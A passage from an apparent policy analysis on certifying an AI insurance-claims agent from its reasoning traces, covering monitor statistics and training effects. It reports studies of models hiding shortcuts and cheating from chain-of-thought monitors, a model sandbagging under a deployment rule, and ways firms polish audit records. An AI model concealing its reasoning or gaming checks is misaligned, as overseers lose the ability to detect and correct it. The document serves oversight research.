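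The supplier also has a commercial interest in a good result, because it could lose a customer if the system fails certification. The certifier can still use the supplier's model as one reader of the record, but it should test that model and an outside one on the same known breaches, and it should not let the supplier choose the instructions.

### What no flags in 3,000 traces can prove

Suppose the certifier draws 3,000 traces at random and its reader flags none. Let p be the share of all decisions that break the rule, and s the chance that the reader flags a decision that does. If the reader never flags a clean trace, the chance of seeing no flags in n traces is

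(1 − ps)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, that happens when ps is about 3/n, so the bound on the flagged rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, and the bound on the true rate is 3/(ns).

| Breaches the reader flags | Upper bound on the true rate | Out of 60,000 claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 60 |
| 40% | 0.25% | 150 |
| 10% | 1% | 600 |
| 0% | None | Any number |

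Vets make the same kind of calculation when they declare a herd or a country free of a cattle disease. The authorities first choose a low prevalence that they want to rule out, and "free" then means that a survey would very probably have found the infection if it had been that common (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). A certificate for the claims agent would likewise need to state the rate of breaches that the certifier has ruled out.

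The value of s is the chance that a breach leaves a mark in the trace multiplied by the chance that the reader notices the mark. If half of all breaches leave a mark and the reader notices 80% of the marks, s is 40%. A certifier that tests its reader only on traces that openly mention nationality would measure 80% and calculate a bound of 0.125%, half the correct figure. The measurement is also uncertain. A reader that catches 20 of 50 known breaches might have a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 54%, and at 28% the bound rises to about 0.36%.

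If breaches leave no mark in the record, s is zero and a sample of any size gives no bound. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in a hard medical task. Among diagnoses that the models almost never got right without a trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the traces almost never showed this influence. A model might, for instance, need its trace to convert laboratory values and then take account of another attribute in a single internal step. Similarly, the claims agent could need its trace to calculate depreciation but react to a passport in a single internal step. Bürger and colleagues tested four models from two open families. They expect traces to become monitorable when the behaviour itself takes many consecutive steps of reasoning.

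An overall bound can also hide a problem in a small group. In the earlier example, 150 of the 3,000 claimants share a nationality, and the agent refuses an extra three in every hundred of them because of it. Those refusals are 0.15% of all decisions, below the 0.25% bound. For the group alone, a reader that catches 40% of such cases gives a bound of 3/(150 × 0.4), or 5%, so a clean result would not rule out a 3% rate of discriminatory refusals. Vets concentrate their tests where infection is most likely, and a certifier could likewise read more files from this group. Reading 1,500 of them would lower the group's bound to about 0.5%.

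Finding no flags at all can be a warning. According to the formula in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection*, which allows for false alarms, a reader that wrongly flags 1% of clean traces should produce about 30 flags in 3,000 traces. If it produces none, something is probably broken. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe such a failure at a small company whose AI agent takes food and drink orders. The automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had noted a suspected fault in 125, but only technical failures could trigger the gate. A certifier can guard against this by slipping known breaches into the sample.

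When the reader does flag some traces, the certifier can correct the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula that uses error rates measured on cases labelled by people:

corrected rate = (flagged share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

With 60 flags in 3,000, a true positive rate of 40% and a true negative rate of 99%, the corrected estimate is about 2.6%, compared with a raw rate of 2%.

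All these figures assume that every decision had the same chance of entering the sample. If the insurer picks the files, the bound no longer holds, because the insurer can search its archive first, as described earlier, and submit a clean sample whatever the agent has done. Even if the certifier draws the sample, a cautious certifier has to count any traces the insurer cannot produce as possible breaches, and 30 missing traces would push the bound above 1%.

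### A licensing statement for the insurer

Li and colleagues include the link-by-link marking described earlier in a licensing statement, a short account of which conclusions the evidence permits. The statement also names the property, the scope, the material examined, the reader and the baseline. A conclusion is licensed if every link it needs is supported, conditionally licensed if some links are assumed but none is unsupported, and not licensed if any link is unsupported.

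Suppose the certifier reads raw traces on the model provider's premises. It tests its reader on 50 traces rewritten to give nationality as a reason for the decision and 50 clean ones, with the same number of refusals in each set. In a separate test, it adds a broker's note recommending refusal to some files, to check whether an influence unrelated to nationality shows up in the traces. The certifier's statement could then look like this.

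| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Nationality does not affect the agent's decisions |
| Scope | One version of the agent; 3,000 decisions drawn at random by the certifier from 60,000 |
| Material | Raw traces and decisions |
| Reader | An AI model from another supplier, with fixed instructions |
| Baseline | A rule that looks only at the decision, which is right in 50 of the 100 test cases |
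| Model to trace | **Unsupported.** The broker's note changed 40 decisions, but only 14 traces acknowledged it |
| Trace to decision | **Assumed.** The provider does not accept edited reasoning, so nobody has tested whether the decisions depend on it |
| Trace and decision to reader | **Supported.** The reader flagged 40 of the 50 rewritten traces and none of the clean ones |
| Licensed | Using the reader to find traces that openly give nationality as a ground |
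| Conditionally licensed | Treating a decision as based on the grounds in its trace |
| Not licensed | Certifying that nationality does not affect decisions |

The insurer could fairly object that a broker's note is different from a passport. Li and colleagues allow the label "unsupported" for inconclusive evidence, so it does not mean that the link is absent. The insurer could ask for the same test with nationality, but any decision that changed would then count against the certificate.

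The three labels are also coarse. A reader that catches 80% of openly stated breaches gets the same "supported" label as one that catches them all, so the certifier should publish the catch rate as well. If the reader flagged nothing in the sample, the certifier could sign a narrower statement that, with 95% confidence, the agent openly gave nationality as a reason in no more than about 0.125% of the year's traces.

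## How grading the record in training changes it

A statement like that would lose most of its value if the developer had penalised the model during training for writing about nationality. The penalty would lower the share of traces that mention nationality, which is all the certifier has counted, but it might not change any of the model's decisions.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first clearly demonstrated in 2025 how grading the record in training can change it. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could cheat on and lowered its reward when a second model found an intention to cheat in its traces. The model learned to keep the intention out of its traces but went on cheating at a significant rate. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a later conference paper, describes the result as traces containing bad behaviour that the monitor cannot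 detect.

### Why a penalty can remove the words and leave the behaviour

A penalty on the trace z adds a term to the earlier reward rule, which rewarded only the correct answer y:

R(z, a) = [a = y] − λ·m(z),

where [a = y] is 1 for an answer marked correct and 0 otherwise, m(z) is 1 if the monitor flags the trace and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose honest work on a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, while a shortcut always gets the answer marked correct. With the penalty λ set to 0.5, honest work earns an average reward of 0.2, a shortcut disclosed in the trace earns 0.5, and an undisclosed shortcut earns 1. Doubling the penalty reduces the reward for the disclosed shortcut to 0, below honest work, but the undisclosed one still earns 1. No value of λ makes honest work the best choice as long as the monitor reads only the trace.

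Training can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally, so the model must first take the shortcut silently by chance before training can make that more common. If the model has to write the shortcut down in recognisable words to carry it out, the penalty may push it back to honest work, but it can refuse a claim because of a passport without writing that down.

A well-meant penalty could put the insurer's agent in this position. Suppose the developer trains the agent to reproduce the insurer's past decisions, and some staff used to refuse claims because of the claimant's nationality. In those files y is a refusal, so an agent that picks up the pattern earns more reward. If the compliance department then asks for a penalty on traces that mention nationality, the agent earns the most reward by copying the refusals and giving some other reason for them.

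In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to pass the visible tests for short programming problems while evading a monitor that read its traces. They then chose a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its reasoning. It cheated on 86.3% of the problems and properly solved 11.2%. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheats and 2.9% of the other solutions, so a flag was, if anything, slight evidence that the model had not cheated. Because they chose this version for its concealment, the figures suggest how strong the effect can be, but not how common it is.

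### Google's accidental penalty

A developer can also apply such a penalty by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the measurements. They come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

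| What Google measured | Change over the run | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Features of solutions that go with shortcuts | Up 26% | Their level at the start |
| Words to do with shortcuts | Down 61% | Their frequency at the start |
| Shortcuts that the model took silently | From 11.2% to 36.4% | All shortcuts at that stage |

The 61% measures the fall in suspicious words, not the fall in admitted shortcuts. At the end of the run, the model still admitted almost two thirds of its shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as their typical features did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number the model admitted fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. An auditor who compared the two stages by searching for suspicious words would have reported a great improvement, although the model was probably taking more shortcuts.

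Google also looked at a comparable run after it had hidden the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the other one. The passage doesn't compare the shortcuts themselves across the two runs. Models often get better at finding shortcuts as training goes on, so the 26% rise may have had nothing to do with the penalty.

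### Accidents without a measured effect

OpenAI has disclosed a similar fault and found no clear damage. It built software to detect training on traces, ran it over past training and found that some graders, the language models that score a model's attempts, had access to the traces. Redwood Research staff, who saw an early draft of OpenAI's account, commented on it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to the review, a comparable mistake at Anthropic exposed the traces of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of training episodes. The review gives no measured effect for these models.

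OpenAI thought its mistake did little harm, for several reasons. Graders that could see the trace gave much the same scores as graders that could not. Guan and colleagues' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages, and it was no different when OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the fault. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also deliberately graded traces in experiments, all but one of which used more graded samples than any released model had received. The properties it examined, such as how confident the traces sounded, did not change substantially.

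Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees, and writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentions a dangerous goal in one affected trace in a thousand, and the grader marks down only those traces, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3%.

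The comparison of graders is also too coarse to rule out a small influence. The reviewer thinks that seeing the trace could have changed the grader's verdict in 1% of cases without showing up in OpenAI's data. The reviewer guesses that training on this scale may involve ten trillion tokens, and 1% of 1.5% of that is 1.5 billion. Much of the published research on how quickly grading damages traces used less training than that. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive.

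The insurer's certifier needs to find rare statements. In the earlier example, the agent refuses four or five claims in 3,000 because of nationality. A provider could accidentally train the model to stop mentioning nationality in those cases, run its standard monitorability tests and honestly report that nothing had changed.

### Pressure from grading only the answers

Training can change the trace even when graders see only the answer, because in most systems the same model writes both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two mechanisms. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may generalise this to all its text, including the trace. And because the answer depends on the text before it, a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

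In one of the paper's experiments, a small model received questions with a hint. The correct answers were random, so the model could get them right only by using the hint. When training penalised answers that mentioned the hint, the model kept using it but mentioned it much less often in its traces, even though the traces were not graded. The researchers tried two remedies: having separate models write the trace and the answer, and changing the training update so that it no longer rewarded traces for leading to safe-looking answers. These worked well in two of three settings, but in the third they made the model much worse at the task.

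An insurer's refusal letters must not contain insulting or unlawful remarks, so a developer that trains an agent to write them will penalise any that mention nationality. Penalising these letters may also lower the rate at which the agent's reasoning traces mention nationality, even though no one would call it tampering with evidence. Nobody has measured this effect for this agent.

Korbak and colleagues describe a less direct route, through human judgement. If people who rate a model's answers can also see its traces, the traces may influence their ratings. If a developer then trains a scoring program on those ratings and uses it to grade the model's answers, it passes on the raters' preferences about reasoning to the model, even though the program never receives a trace.

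Penalties on length can also damage the reasoning record, even though they don't target particular content. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, rewarding short traces only when the answer was correct. A language model rated how much of the necessary reasoning each trace contained and how easily a person could follow it, on a scale from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of difficult science questions and by less than 0.1 on general knowledge questions. These losses are modest, and shorter traces are cheaper for every customer, so commercial developers are unlikely to give up length penalties to satisfy certifiers.

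### What a clean record is worth after grading

How much this matters to a certifier depends on how often a system that breaks the rule can produce a clean record. Suppose that 1,000 companies apply for a certificate and one system in ten breaks the rule. Compliant systems yield a clean record 95% of the time, because the reader sometimes raises a false alarm. Systems that break the rule yield a clean record 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system with a clean record breaks the rule is

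(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.885 ≈ 3.4%.

The certifier's estimate of the risk started at 10%, so reading the record has cut it by about two thirds. Now suppose that grading in training raises the 30% to 90% and changes nothing else.

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Before grading | After grading |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant, clean record | 855 | 855 |
| Breaks the rule, clean record | 30 | 90 |
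| Compliant, flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Breaks the rule, flagged | 70 | 10 |
| **Chance that a clean record hides a breach** | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| **Chance that a flagged system breaks the rule** | 61% | 18% |

The certifier now learns almost nothing from a clean record, because 9.5% of systems with one are noncompliant, compared with 10% of all applicants. Flags are also less useful, since most flagged systems are now compliant. But the share of applicants with a clean record has risen from 88.5% to 94.5%, so a regulator that tracked only this figure would think the industry was improving.

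Penalties on traces might also make systems behave better. Korbak and colleagues, who want developers to protect traces, accept that supervising the reasoning could lead a model to reason more safely, and that a developer might sensibly trade some monitorability for this. Suppose the penalty cuts the number of systems that break the rule from 100 to 50 in 1,000, but again lets 90% of them produce a clean record. The public is better off overall, but the certifier now approves 45 systems that break the rule, up from 30 before the penalty.

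### Selection without any training on traces

A certification requirement can influence reasoning records even if no developer grades them. An insurer can usually choose among several versions of its agent, with different instructions, settings or underlying models. If it submits whichever version produces a clean record, the requirement favors clean records much as grading would.

Whether this does harm depends on what differs between the versions. If each has its own independent one-in-ten chance of breaking the rule, then the version that passes has the same 3.4% chance as in the first calculation, and dropping the versions that fail is what a certifier should want. But versions built on the same model often share its faults. Suppose that either all of an insurer's versions break the rule or none does, and that luck and wording decide which of them produce a clean record. An insurer whose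 versions all break the rule then has a chance of

1 − 0.7ᵏ

of finding at least one clean record among k versions, if the results are independent. With three versions the chance is 66%, and with seven it is 92%. If every applicant tried seven versions, about 9.3% of the systems that passed would break the rule. That is nearly as bad as the result of grading in training, and nobody has trained on a trace or falsified anything.

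Something similar can happen at a single developer over several generations of models. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers use monitors to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks, and that this may put evolutionary pressure on traces across training runs. Developers use the monitor to find the loopholes that models write about, so the loopholes that remain may tend to be ones that models exploit without mentioning them.

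A certifier adds to this pressure whenever it returns the failing traces and invites the insurer to apply again. The insurer needs those traces to correct a real fault, so withholding them is not a good solution. The certifier can at least ask how many versions the insurer tried and read the traces of the ones it dropped. If nationality appeared in the traces of six versions but not the seventh, the certifier should ask what makes the seventh different before accepting its clean record.

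### Keeping the trace out of training

Developers can try to avoid these changes by keeping the trace as a held-out channel, a source of evidence they leave out of training so that it can serve as an independent check. In a summary of *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor recommends this for the most informative and fragile sources. The held-out source should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training. A trace only partly meets this condition, because grading the answers can change the trace too.

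The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) similarly advises developers, "all else equal", not to train traces to "look nice". For the same reason, it does not recommend publishing them. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on publication, because it could let users report problems they see in the traces but would also create legal and reputational risks that tempt developers to clean the traces up. A certifier that reads traces in confidence avoids the publicity, but a valuable certificate creates much the same temptation.

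An outsider would find it very hard to verify that a developer had held the trace out of training. The claim covers every grader in every stage of training, and a developer can be wrong about it in good faith, as OpenAI could have been before it ran its detection software. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones, so a new model could inherit damage from an older one even if OpenAI held the trace out of the new model's training.

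To check the claim properly, a certifier would need the code that computes the reward, a list of what each grader could read, the detection software's results for every training run, and the origin of any training examples that other models wrote. It would also need to know whether the developer had rejected candidate models because of their traces, which the training code would not show. The insurer has none of this, and even METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover training.

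Redwood's reviewer describes three ways to read a developer's account. A reader who assumes that every gap has an innocent explanation would find OpenAI's case very reasonable. One who disregards claims without published evidence would find it somewhat weaker. One who suspects the company of selecting evidence to reassure the public would find it "absolutely not convincing". The reviewer mostly takes the middle position, which suits a research organisation commenting on a voluntary disclosure. A certifier should be closer to the suspicious reader's position, because its value lies in its independence.

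Keeping the trace out of grading may also not be enough to preserve it. Drawing on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated.

### Training a model to leave better evidence

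Anwar and colleagues propose to train traces for monitorability instead of only protecting them. Their method never shows the model a monitor's verdict, so it does not point to a particular monitor that the model could learn to evade. For each question x, the model produces n pairs of a trace zᵢ and an output oᵢ. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the output, the reward for each pair is

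rᵢ = log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [ (1/n) Σₖ P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ].

The reward is high if the model's own trace makes its output much more likely than the other traces for the same question do. A trace of empty phrases that would fit any output gets no reward. A further constraint limits how much the output that follows a given trace can change, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code.

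They applied this to the model that had cheated on 86.3% of its problems. Cheating fell to 26.6%, and properly solved problems rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor now caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other solutions. The share of problems with an undetected cheat therefore fell from about 85% to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. For GPT-OSS-120B, the method restored 56% of the monitorability lost on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

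The method would probably help the insurer less. It rewards a trace for what it adds beyond the question, and the question already includes the claimant's nationality. If the agent always refuses a certain file because of the passport, all its traces predict the refusal equally well and earn zero, whether or not they mention the passport. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its traces.

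OpenAI has tried to create separate evidence that it can safely grade. After a model answers, OpenAI asks it for a "confession", a report on what a good answer should have achieved, whether its answer did so, and any doubts or judgement calls. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that training rewards this report only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps the reward for its answer and can earn another by admitting how it cheated.

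Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward for a confession, even when the judge is easy to fool about the answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Tricking the judge earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but a model that cheated can instead point to the trick, which the judge can check. If the judge accepts the honest account more than half the time, honesty earns more reward for the confession.

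One experiment used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge missed a larger share of the failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, in which it reported whether its answers had met the requirements. Their accuracy still rose to nearly 100%, presumably because a weak judge can verify a miscount once it is pointed out.

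In other tests, on kinds of misbehaviour that the confession training did not cover, the trained model was more likely to admit that its bad behaviour had made it fail an objective. The exception was a test in which a model might deliberately do badly because a rule barred high scorers from deployment, where confessions seemed to get worse. Most of these apparent failures were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain why.

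The missing reason is a serious gap for a certifier who wants to know a system's reasons. Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with traces on the tests by Guan and colleagues, some of which measure whether a hint or a bias influenced an answer. In many cases a monitor did worse with the confession than with the trace, though in some the confession improved its score. Confessions were also more likely to be wrong when models had misunderstood a task than when they had broken a rule on purpose. An agent that reacts to a passport without writing anything down may have nothing to point to that the judge could check.

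Unlike traces, confessions work even for models that write no reasoning, and they do not depend on the trace staying legible. The insurer could ask its agent after every decision whether nationality had played a part. Barak and colleagues regard confessions and traces as complementary, since a model may honestly answer the questions people ask but stay silent about what they did not think to ask. According to Taylor, many of the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* thought that training for honesty could become a central part of oversight with enough work, but they disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use.

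The design also depends on keeping the reward for confessing separate from the consequences of the confession. OpenAI can do this in training, without penalizing the model for what it admits, but a certifier can't, because it has to refuse a system that admits to breaking the rule. If the insurer then tries other versions until one no longer confesses, it puts confessions under the same selection pressure as traces.

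## Why companies seeking a certificate would shape the record

A developer may grade traces in training without a certificate in mind, but a company that applies for one has a direct motive to make the record look clean. If traces are flagged, it can lose the certificate and the customers who ask for it. The applicant also chooses the model, writes the agent's instructions and often assembles the certification file. Many of the ways it can use this control are legal, and some are good practice.

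### What an applicant can do to its record

The insurer starts shaping the record when it chooses a model. If two models settle claims equally well, but one model's reasoning cites policy clauses while the other's includes remarks about the claimant's background, the insurer will probably buy the first. It has done nothing wrong, though the first model may be no fairer than the second.

The company then writes the agent's instructions. Telling a claims agent to "base every decision on the policy terms and cite the clause" is sensible and may make the agent fairer. It will probably also make the traces look better even if the agent stays just as unfair. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a request for honesty and fairness similarly made the cynical model's rationales look better. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of wording by rewriting an agent's reasoning while keeping its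 actions the same. It describes AI judges that accept an agent's claims of progress even when nothing the agent observed supports them.

Regular reporting gives the insurer more choices. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates an auditor who compares a company's reported figures with the truth and objects only when the gap is too large to be chance. The simulated company can report old figures, keep to one flattering definition, calculate five versions of a measure and report the best, shrink its sample when results are poor, or report honestly only in the periods it knows the auditor will check.

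A company can use some of these methods without making a false statement. If the five versions scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of four percentage points, as in the simulation, the best will be about 4.7 points too high on average. An insurer could likewise choose the grading method that gives the highest faithfulness score and report that score truthfully.

Shrinking the sample helps because the auditor's tolerance for a reported rate m based on n cases is

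1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

At a reported compliance rate of 90%, this margin is 1.9 points for 1,000 cases but 5.9 points for 100, so an exaggeration of five points would fail with 1,000 cases and pass with 100. Burnat and Davidson find that a minimum sample size counters this trick, and that extra audits after a suspicious result counter others. Random audit dates prevent a company from behaving well only during audits, provided the auditor keeps the dates secret. These findings come from simulations with chosen settings, so they don't show how often real companies do such things.

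*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) shows that a provider can also pass a licensing test by mixing evidence from several poor models, if the regulator designed the test only to catch each model on its own.

Hiding the reasoning takes even less effort. An insurer can leave the provider's summaries turned off and cite its customers' privacy. Privacy is a respectable reason, so the certifier cannot treat the missing text as evidence of wrongdoing.

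Other methods are plainly dishonest. The insurer could delete awkward traces and describe the file as complete, rewrite them, or give the agent stricter instructions during the audit, much as carmakers have used defeat devices to cut emissions only during tests. In most places this would risk liability for fraud or breach of contract. But a dishonest practice may have a lawful equivalent. An insurer that secretly runs its agent ten times on each claim and submits the most respectable trace deceives the certifier. If it openly builds the agent to make ten attempts and act on the best-argued one, it gets much the same record and can call the design quality control.

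### How a readable system fails and an opaque one passes

A certifier can unintentionally push companies towards opaque systems. In an invented example, the certifier withholds a certificate if even one of 3,000 traces gives nationality as the reason for a refusal, and its reader never misses such a statement. Two insurers apply, each with a different agent.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
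| Claims in the sample refused because of nationality | 2 | 5 |
| Chance that the trace of such a refusal says so | 80% | 5% |
| Chance of getting the certificate | 4% | 77% |

Agent B discriminates more than twice as often as Agent A but is about 19 times as likely to pass. Agent A's engineers could also find the two bad decisions and work out what went wrong, while Agent B's engineers probably wouldn't know they had a problem. If the first insurer finds out why it failed, its cheapest way to pass is to buy Agent B.

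Developers already have commercial reasons to build models that write less down. Davies and Bearman point to research models that reason in internal states instead of text, an approach that could make models cheaper to run and more capable. Nobody has confirmed that a leading model works entirely this way. Press reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design, which would let it do more reasoning between written words, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed those reports. The company does say that Astra can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. A certificate that depends on clean traces would give customers their own reason to want such models.

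The reaction to Astra also suggests that candour exposes a developer to criticism. OpenAI came under heavy scrutiny, including from the US senator Chris Van Hollen, after it disclosed the model's reduced monitorability. Davies and Bearman conclude that disclosure discourages developers from letting monitorability decline, although not strongly enough in this case, since OpenAI released the model anyway. But the critics were responding to a published measurement, and a developer that had never made the measurement would have given them much less evidence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have disclosed similar difficulties, so the risk of criticism has not silenced the leading developers so far.

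Davies and Bearman want all developers to report the same indicators. Each developer may hesitate to make sacrifices for monitorability unless it knows that its competitors are making them too, and common reporting would give it some assurance. A certifier could apply the same idea by refusing to count an agent's clean record unless the agent has shown in tests that it usually admits the influence in question. That rule would exclude Agent B, but Agent A would still fail because of what it admitted.

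### Paying for the part that someone can measure

Economists have studied this kind of distortion for decades. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared that they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills that the tests measured.

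In the model, a worker divides effort between a task that can't be measured, t₁, and one that can, t₂. How tiring the work is depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The worker receives a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α on the measured result. If α is above zero, only hours spent on the measured task earn anything extra, so the worker puts every hour into it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some of that care, the best contract of this kind includes no bonus for punctuality, even if punctuality is valuable and the builder does not mind risk.

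The insurer's compliance team has a similar choice. It could run the agent on thousands of altered files to find out whether nationality changes decisions, but none of that work would appear in the traces. Or it could reword the instructions until the traces look clean, which might take an afternoon. If the certificate is based on traces, only the rewording would help the insurer get it.

The case for removing the bonus altogether may not hold here. A fixed fee works for the builder because people in the model do a certain amount of work willingly. An insurer has some reasons of its own to treat customers fairly, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting its reputation, but if those are weak, it may do little without a reward.

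The two tasks also compete in the model, but in practice one may make the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a larger bonus is right in that case. For example, an engineer who reads traces to pass an audit may discover a real fault in the line "foreign passport, probably fraud". The engineer can then correct the agent or tell it not to mention passports. Either change cleans up the record, so the benefit of rewarding clean traces depends on which one the company chooses.

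### How much weight the record should get

A certifier can give the record some weight without fully trusting it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how strongly a decision should depend on data that people can manipulate, such as a borrower's credit file or the text of a website that wants a high search ranking. A simplified version of the paper's model fits the certifier's problem.

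Each applicant has a true level of compliance, η, and a gaming ability, γ, which stands for how good it is at polishing a record and how willing it is to do so. The certifier sees only the record x and estimates compliance as βx, where β is the weight it gives the record. One unit of polish raises the estimate by β. If b units of polish cost b²/(2γ), the applicant stops at b = βγ and submits

x = η + βγ.

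The more weight the certifier gives the record, the more polish it contains. If every applicant polished equally, the certifier could subtract the same amount from each record and lose nothing. It loses information because some companies polish more than others and it cannot tell which. Measured relative to the average applicant, η and γ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The error in an estimate is βx − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η, so the mean squared error is

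(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term comes from giving too little weight to real differences in compliance, and the second from polish that gets into the estimate.

| Weight on the record (β) | Share of the variation in records that reflects true compliance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 100% | 1 |
| 0.59 (best weight fixed in advance) | 74% | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (self-consistent weight) | 68% | 0.318 |
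| 1 (take it at face value) | 50% | 1 |

A certifier that takes records at face value does no better than one that ignores them and assumes every applicant is average. The estimate is wrong by γ in the first case and by η in the second, and γ and η both have a variance of 1.

An experienced certifier would notice the polish. It could investigate some applicants thoroughly, compare their true compliance with their records, and find that the best weight is 1/(1 + β²). When it adopts the new weight, applicants change how much they polish, so the certifier has to adjust again. This process settles at about β = 0.68, where β = 1/(1 + β²). The certifier is then making the best possible use of the records it receives.

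The certifier could still do better by getting more informative records. A weight of 0.68 is already the best for the current set of records, so lowering it slightly makes almost no difference to how well the certifier uses them, but it does reduce the polish in the next set. The gain outweighs the loss until the weight reaches about 0.59. Most of the improvement comes from not taking the record at face value, since going from 0.68 to 0.59 lowers the error by only about 9%.

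To get even that, the certifier has to keep the weight at 0.59 after applicants have prepared their records for it. A weight of 0.74 would then give the best estimate, lowering the error to about 0.258. But if applicants come to expect 0.74, they polish their records more and the error rises to about 0.37. Further adjustments lead back to a weight of 0.68.

Competition makes it even harder for a certifier to limit the weight it gives to traces. Frankel and Kartik argue that a bank among many banks, or a college among many colleges, will use all the information in the data, because holding back would hardly change how applicants behave. The same would be true of one certifier among many. Frankel and Kartik suggest government intervention, and for AI a published standard could cap the weight that every certifier gives to traces. They also advise cutting the weight most where data are easiest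 to manipulate, so the cap should be tighter for an agent's wording than for a log that outside software recorded.

The model fits reasoning traces badly in several ways. It assumes that an unpolished record would reveal compliance perfectly, but traces leave out real reasons even when nobody polishes them. If every record also contains an independent error with a variance of 1, the mean squared error becomes (1 − β)² + β⁴ + β². The best weight falls to about 0.42, with an error of 0.544, and the self-consistent weight falls to about 0.45, with an error of 0.547. Promising to underweight the record then gains almost nothing, because the main problem is that the record is inaccurate even without polishing.

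In the model, polish also becomes gradually harder to add. But adding a line to the agent's instructions takes the same effort whether the weight is 0.68 or 0.59, so a company would do it in either case. Polish in the model is also pure waste, whereas an instruction to disregard nationality might make the agent disregard it. Frankel and Kartik accept that more weight can be right when the decision-maker values the behaviour that the incentive produces. The model therefore gives a certifier a reason to put less weight on traces than they seem to deserve, but it doesn't show that the weight should be 0.59.

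### Setting the bar when applicants can fake

A certifier either grants or refuses a certificate, a decision similar to the one in *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022). In that paper, an applicant can secretly make itself look better than it is, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. The best test depends on how high that cost is.

In a hypothetical case, the law requires 70 points out of 100 for compliance, a certificate is worth €1 million to the applicant, and each faked point costs €50,000. The certifier should set the pass mark at 90. A company with a true score of 69 would have to spend €1.05 million to reach it, which is more than the certificate is worth, while a company with a true score of 75 would spend only €750,000. Every compliant company therefore passes, and the others do not try. The drawback is that honest companies with scores between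 70 and 90 have to exaggerate to pass.

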